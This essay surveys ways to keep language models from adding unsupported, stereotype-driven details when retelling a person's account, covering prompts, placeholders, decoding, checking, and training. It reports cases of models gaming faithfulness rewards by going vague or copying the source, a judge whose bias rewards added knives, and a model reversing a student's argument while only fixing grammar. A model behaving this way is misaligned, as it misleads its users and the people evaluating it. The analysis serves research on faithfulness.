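One student concluded that the advantages of self-driving cars did not outweigh the disadvantages, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. When Claude Haiku edited the passage for grammar, it reversed this point, writing that the disadvantages did not outweigh the advantages. It also removed "perhaps" and added that the tension over these cars would last "until production costs are reduced", though the student's passage did not mention production costs.

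However, the models had also received the expert's feedback, which often concerned the content, so some of the changes may have come from following the feedback instead of the instruction. The embeddings also measure a shift in meaning, which can come from omissions and rewording as well as additions.

When Abdulhai and colleagues asked models to make only the necessary corrections to students' writing, the models still used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the students had. This matters for retellings because even one adjective, such as "young" or "aggressive", can add a detail about a robber.

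A more specific instruction might work better, such as "Don't give the man's age, weapon or motive unless the account does." The prompt could also include the definition and worked examples that helped ChatGPT to detect circumstantial inferences. But whoever writes the instruction has to predict which gaps the model will fill. Mentioning a weapon could also lead the model to add one, because irrelevant words in a prompt easily affect what a model writes. Nobody seems to have compared general and specific instructions on accounts with known gaps.

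### Marking the gap or asking about it

An instruction to leave out a detail is hard to follow if the document seems to need that detail. A police report on a speeding driver normally explains how the officer measured the speed. If the recording doesn't include this, a model can guess, omit it or mark the gap.

Axon's Draft One inserts placeholders where information is missing. In a sample report from Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives*, an officer stops a driver in a school zone and lets them off with a warning. The report contains seven placeholders, including "[INSERT method of speed determination]" and "[INSERT justification for issuing a warning instead of a citation]". The second leaves the officer's motive open, which is the kind of gap that is hardest to check once the model has filled it. A placeholder gives the model something natural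 to write where it might otherwise guess, and it shows the officer that information is missing.

The placeholders still follow a script for traffic stops, and their wording can suggest an answer. "[INSERT description of weapon]" would imply that there was a weapon, much as a misleading question does, whereas "[INSERT whether the man was armed, if known]" would leave that open. The officer may also fill the space with what usually happens. One placeholder in the sample is for any final safety advice to the driver, and an officer who has made hundreds of such stops could easily write the usual advice without remembering whether they gave it this time.

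The expert ratings in Axon's comparison of finished reports (59 of each kind, after a correction) don't show how officers filled the placeholders, or whether the placeholders reduced additions in the drafts. The Draft One reports used fewer words for vigorous actions, such as "run", when describing suspects. That is an improvement if officers tend to exaggerate, but a milder word is less faithful if the suspect actually ran.

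A model can also ask the teller about a missing detail. "Did you notice whether he had anything in his hands?" leaves the answer open, whereas "What weapon did he have?" assumes there was a weapon. If the teller says the man had a knife, the knife becomes part of the account. This only works if "I don't know" is an acceptable answer and the retelling then leaves the gap open. Asking also takes up the time of someone who may be frightened or tired, so it makes sense to ask only about details the reader needs.

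### Giving the account more weight than the model's habits

Another approach changes how the model picks its words. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed *context-aware decoding*. At every step, the model calculates the probability of each possible next token twice, once with the source text in its input and once without it. The method then favours tokens that the source makes more likely:

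new probability ∝ p(y | account) × [p(y | account) / p(y | no account)]^α

Here y is the next token, and ∝ means that the results must be scaled to add up to 1. α controls the size of the adjustment, and α = 0 gives ordinary decoding. *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization* (2023) interprets the ratio as how strongly a token is associated with the presence of the source.

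Shi and colleagues used a strength of 0.5 for summaries and 1 for texts that contradict what a model has learned. The method raised the factual consistency scores of all eight models they tested, on two collections of news articles. LLaMA 30B's score on one-sentence summaries rose from 47.7 to 66.4. These models are now obsolete, and the gains can be much smaller in models that developers have already trained to summarise. In *SCOPE*, Duong, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a version of Llama 2 7B with such training. Its faithfulness score rose only from 56.3 to 57.6 for news and from 80.7 to 81.7 for everyday conversations.

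The method works well against a word that the model would write regardless of the source. The knife is different, because the account makes the model more likely to write it. Suppose the model must choose between a weapon and one neutral alternative. The first two columns below contain invented values, and the others are calculated from the formula.

| | Without the account | With the account | Strength 0.5 | Strength 1 |
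|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 5% | 30% | 55% | 78% |
| Neutral alternative | 95% | 70% | 45% | 22% |

At strength 1, the weapon gets 0.30² / 0.05 = 1.8 and the alternative gets 0.70² / 0.95 ≈ 0.52. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 78% and 22%. The method more than doubles the chance of an added weapon here because it can't distinguish a word that the account supports from one that the account merely brings to mind.

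But this need not happen everywhere in a retelling. When the method calculates probabilities without the account, it still includes the words the model has already written. After "Last night a man", those words don't suggest a robbery, so the account makes a big difference. After "Last night a man demanded someone's phone and threatened them with", the retelling alone makes a weapon likely. If the probability of a weapon is 40% without the account and 30% with it, the method lowers it to about 22%.

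An example from Shi and colleagues fits this explanation. An article reported the death of the Irish actor Lally without giving his age. With ordinary decoding, the model's summary ended by saying he had died "aged 82", but with context-aware decoding, the summary gave no age. In the first summary, the preceding words about his death were enough to suggest an age, with or without the article. But a single pair of outputs could differ by chance. A proper test would count additions separately at the beginning and end of sentences.

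Context-aware decoding also roughly doubles the computation, because the model has to run twice. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

### Checking the draft and repairing it

A system can instead let the model write freely and then remove what the account doesn't support. In the invented retelling at the start, this would reduce "a young man with a knife stopped someone" to "a man stopped someone".

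Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Summarization*, built ProMem, a system that checks a chatbot's draft memories against the conversation. It matches each memory to the most relevant turn, and an entailment model checks whether that turn supports it. If not, a language model splits the memory into smaller facts, and the entailment model checks each one. Another language model then revises or discards the facts that failed. Because the system splits the memory first, it can delete an unsupported detail, such as a knife, without also deleting the robbery.

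In Yang and colleagues' tests on *HaluMem*, ProMem's memories scored 94.7% for accuracy, compared with 86.3% for Mem0. (*HaluMem*'s own comparison, in which Mem0 scored 61%, used a different accuracy measure.) ProMem also found 81% of the facts it should have stored, compared with 43% for Mem0, but used about 16% more tokens. Yang and colleagues argue that the extra token use is reasonable because a system writes a memory once and may use it many times. ProMem also searches for events that its first draft missed, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to its checks for unsupported facts.

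The check can fail if the conversation includes the chatbot's own guesses. Suppose the chatbot has asked, "Did you report the man with the knife?" That question might be the most relevant turn for the memory "The robber had a knife," and it seems to support it. For facts about the user, the system should accept only the user's own words as evidence.

While the model writes its draft, *AgenticSum*, the system for clinical notes, measures how much of the model's attention goes to the source and how much to the words it has already written. It uses this measure and an entailment check to flag sentences with weak support, then revises only those. According to the paper, this produced better summaries than a single draft on two sets of clinical records, by automatic scores and in human evaluation.

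The attention measure could miss an added knife for the same reason that context-aware decoding could. If the words "told me to hand over my phone" lead a model to add a knife, the model may attend strongly to those words while writing that detail. The knife would then look well grounded even though the account never mentions one. The entailment check is therefore the more important safeguard here.

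*AgenticSum* also shortens the record before the model writes the draft, keeping only the sentences it ranks as most important. If it dropped the teller's statement that they saw no weapon, it would create a gap for the model to fill, so a later check should use the complete account.

If additions are rare, deleting everything a checker flags would remove many supported claims, about eight for every addition with the two fast models in the earlier example. It is safer to have the system quote the relevant part of the account and ask a person, or revise the sentence only after a second check. Revision can still replace one addition with another, as when a model changes "with a knife" to "in a threatening manner".

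### Training on disturbed inputs

AdvSumm, by Gupta and colleagues, is the method that researchers have tested on a stereotype. It uses *adversarial training*, which exposes a model to small disturbances chosen to cause errors and trains it to give the right output anyway. The reasoning is that when a model changes a person's nationality because of their name, it is reacting too strongly to a small change in its input.

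BART and Flan-T5, the two models in the study, have an encoder and a decoder, as Whisper does. If e stands for the numbers that the encoder produces from a text, AdvSumm replaces them with:

e′ = e + ε × sign(∂L/∂e)

L is the model's error on the correct summary. The sign shows whether increasing each number would raise or lower the error, so every number moves by ε in the direction that raises it. The training then adjusts the model to write the same correct summary from the changed numbers, without anyone having to list names or stereotypes in advance.

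Gupta and colleagues tested this on the biographies in which Ladhak and colleagues had swapped the names. The table shows how often the summaries gave the wrong nationality.

| Model | Ordinary training | AdvSumm |
|---|---|---|
| BART, all names | 5.61% | 1.76% |
| BART, Asian names | 13.41% | 4.42% |
| Flan-T5, all names | 0.76% | 0.72% |

For BART, the method removed more than two thirds of the errors. It also did better than adding training texts that a program had translated into German and back (3.96%). Asian names still caused more errors than other names. Flan-T5 made few errors to begin with and hardly improved.

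The disturbance slightly reduced the quality of the summaries. BART's overlap with reference summaries fell from 43.5 to 40.0 on a scale from 0 to 100. A larger disturbance can make a model much worse. In a test on political news, when the researchers made ε, the size of the disturbance, ten times larger than they preferred, Flan-T5's overlap fell from 41 to 15.

Because the biographies stated each person's nationality, the study doesn't show whether AdvSumm stops a model from filling a gap with a stereotype. One of its outputs gives reason to doubt that it does. An article described a gunman who killed two people in a Texas church before a volunteer guard shot him. The summary after adversarial training added that he had wounded three others, though the article mentioned no one wounded. Reports on shootings usually mention wounded people, so the method left at least one script-like addition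 in place.

It also can't yet be used directly on current chatbots, because most don't have a separate encoder to disturb. Gupta and colleagues leave that problem to future work.

### Training on pairs that differ in one detail

*Preference training* shows a model two outputs for the same input and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. For the station account, the input could be the account with the instruction "Retell this in the third person", followed by these two outputs:

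> **Preferred:** Last night a man stopped someone outside the station and told them to hand over their phone. They gave it to him and ran home.
>
> **Rejected:** Last night a man with a knife stopped someone outside the station and told them to hand over their phone. They gave it to him and ran home.

Because the outputs differ only in "with a knife", the pair tells the model exactly what was wrong. But a model trained only on pairs like this could learn never to mention knives, or simply to prefer shorter sentences. The training set also needs pairs that punish these shortcuts:

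| Account | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| "A man stopped me" | A man stopped someone | A man with a knife stopped someone |
| "A man with a knife stopped me" | A man with a knife stopped someone | A man stopped someone |
| "A man stopped me. I didn't see a weapon" | A man stopped someone, who saw no weapon | An unarmed man stopped someone |

The second pair teaches the model to keep a knife that the teller mentioned. The third teaches it not to turn something the teller didn't see into a fact about the man. The same pairs should appear with many different names, so that the model learns to leave the gap open whoever the robber seems to be.

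Researchers have already made similar material for other purposes. In *BUMP* (2022), people used minimal edits to insert a single error into a correct news summary, to test programs that check faithfulness. *Synthetic Imitation Edit Feedback for Factual Alignment in Clinical Summarization* (2023) used a model's edits to create clinical summaries with unsupported or missing information, and trained another model to prefer the original versions. A follow-up, *SYNFAC-EDIT* (2024), compared two ways of training on such pairs. None of these papers selected errors because they were typical of an event or group.

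Everyday corrections could also supply training pairs. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) points out that when a translator corrects a machine's output, the correction is also a judgement about what was wrong with the original. Similarly, when a teller deletes "with a knife" from a draft, the two versions form a training pair. But tellers probably overlook typical additions more often than odd ones, so their corrections would contain too few of the details that matter most.

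Duong and colleagues make preference pairs without human editing. They train a model to summarise, then have it write summaries while a second model, which can't see the source, supplies randomly chosen tokens. The resulting summaries are fluent but partly ungrounded. Each serves as the rejected output in a pair, with the reference summary as the preferred output.

This method raised Llama 2 7B's score on an automatic measure of faithfulness from 56.3 to 65.1 on BBC news articles and from 80.7 to 83.7 on everyday conversations. In a separate test, where models described tables, people judged the new method's descriptions more faithful in 40% of 125 cases and those from ordinary training more faithful in 15%, with no preference in the rest.

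But the reference summaries for the news articles are a poor standard. They are the journalists' opening sentences, which Maynez and colleagues found mostly unfaithful, so the model was often trained to prefer one unfaithful summary to another. The references' unfaithfulness might also explain why overlap with them fell from 34.9 to 27.6 as faithfulness improved, since a more faithful summary would leave out details that appear only in the reference.

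Duong and colleagues also found a problem that matters for pairs with only one difference. Their training minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β [ log (p(y⁺) / p₀(y⁺)) − log (p(y⁻) / p₀(y⁻)) ] )

Here y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. An output's probability, given the source, is p in the model being trained and p₀ in the model before this training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts.

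The loss depends only on how likely the preferred output is relative to the rejected one. Suppose their probabilities fall from 2% and 1% to 1% and 0.1%. The preferred output was twice as likely as the rejected one and is now ten times as likely, so the loss falls even though the model is less likely to write either of them. When the rejected outputs were too similar to the references, the researchers saw both probabilities fall this way, and the model began to repeat itself. When the rejected outputs were too different from the references, the model learned almost nothing.

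Pairs that differ in only a few words could cause the same problem. A developer could mix them with pairs that differ more, or add a second term to the loss that directly rewards the preferred output. The developer would have to find the right mixture by experiment.

### Rewarding faithful retellings

In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes many outputs, a program scores them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The model can learn to write good retellings without being given examples to copy, but it will also learn any way to score well without being faithful to the account.

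Rewarding a model only for correct final answers can make it less faithful. In *MedAgent-R1* (2026), such training lowered a medical model's score for factual support by 0.43 points, to 2.82, while its combined score for several qualities rose. Adding a reward for faithfulness raised factual support to 4.55. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) found a similar decline in small models that reason about a supplied text. Both studies concern answers to questions, but a developer who judged retellings by one combined score could similarly overlook added details.

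Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, rewarded faithfulness without using a judge. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 short texts with questions whose answers were known in advance. Some of the texts contradicted common knowledge, so that a model couldn't answer from memory. The model being trained wrote a long answer in full sentences and then a short one of a few words. The short answer earned a point if it was correct, and the long answer earned one if the model could work out the correct short answer from it without seeing the text.

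When Llama 3 8B was trained this way, an automatic checker found no unsupported statements in 74.4% of its one-sentence news summaries, up from 64.2%. For its simplified texts, the share rose from 77.1% to 84.4%.

The reward depends only on whether the answer contains the right information, though. If the question is what the man took, "A man with a knife took the phone" gets the same reward as "A man took the phone". All the training questions also had answers, so the model got no practice in leaving a gap open.

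One of the paper's examples shows the effect this may have. A question asked what Greeks say when they break plates, and the supplied passages described a character in an American sitcom who breaks plates and shouts "Opa!" The untrained model replied that the passages didn't include what Greeks say. The trained model suggested that "Opa!" might be a common phrase in Greek culture at such celebrations. Si and colleagues mark the first reply as wrong and the second as right. The inference is correct and would be useful to someone who wants an answer, but the first reply is the better example for a retelling. Training should include questions that the text doesn't answer, such as "Was the man armed?", and reward the model for replying that the answer isn't in the account. This approach worked for mathematics problems from which Shi, Zhao and Song had removed necessary information.

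### Vague, copied and overcautious retellings

A common training reward is the share of a model's claims that the source supports. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) warns that a model can raise this share by giving less detail. A retelling of the robbery with five supported claims and an added knife scores 83%, while "Something happened outside a station" scores 100%. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that also counts detail and relevance to prevent very short answers.

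Rewarding detail in general would push models to invent again, so it is better to reward a retelling for covering what the teller said. Only the phone, the station and the escape would then earn points.

A model can also score well by copying the source. When Si and colleagues rewarded only short answers, Llama 3 8B began to copy phrases from the source even when it was supposed to summarize. GPT-4o rated the quality of Llama's long outputs at 23.5, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with the full method. A copied account contains no additions, but it is useless to someone who asked for a short version or a report in the third person.

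Strict training can also remove inferences that readers need, such as the inference that Johnny is a child in the conversation between Greg and Betsy. The training examples should therefore include some where the preferred output makes a modest inference and some where the rejected output makes a more specific guess. For example, "a young child" could be preferred to both "Johnny" alone and "their son Johnny".

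### When the reward favours the knife

A reward can also reinforce a stereotype. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary of a conversation or a scientific paper. One part of their reward favours summaries that help predict what will matter later. They warn that a model can exploit this part by inventing plausible text that fits the prediction. To prevent this, another part compares how likely the summary is with and without the source material, using the same ratio as context-aware decoding.

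According to the paper, unsupported claims add no reward because they are no more likely with the material than without it. Typical details can be an exception. If an account that mentions no weapon still raises the probability of "weapon" from 5% to 30%, the model gets a positive reward of log(0.30 / 0.05) ≈ 1.8 for adding one. As with context-aware decoding, this applies mainly where the earlier words of the summary don't already suggest a weapon.

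In the conversations, the full method reduced the share of fabricated or distorted claims from 11.0% to 4.3% and more than doubled the average number of supported claims per summary, from 18.7 to 40.3. This made the summaries much more informative, but the figures imply that each one still contained roughly three and a half unsupported claims, about as many as before.

Jeong and colleagues also found evidence that such details can lower user satisfaction. They gave an assistant only the latest part of a conversation and a summary of the rest. When the summaries came from a model rewarded only for the final result, satisfaction was 0.3 points lower on a ten-point scale than with no summary. The researchers attribute this to false assumptions in the summaries.

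A judge that scores retellings can cause a similar problem if it associates robberies with knives. Suppose a retelling gains a point for each claim the judge accepts and loses one for each claim it rejects. If the judge accepts an added knife 60% of the time, adding one gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. If it accepts an added crossbow 10% of the time, adding one loses 0.8 points on average. Training would then teach the model to add knives but not crossbows. The addition rate might fall while the typicality gap grew, and the same judge would score the model as more faithful.

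Accounts with known gaps can avoid this problem in training as well as in measurement. If an account mentions no weapon, the scoring program only has to detect one in the retelling and subtract points. Developers would still need accounts with many kinds of events and gaps, because a model that has learned not to add weapons may still invent motives.
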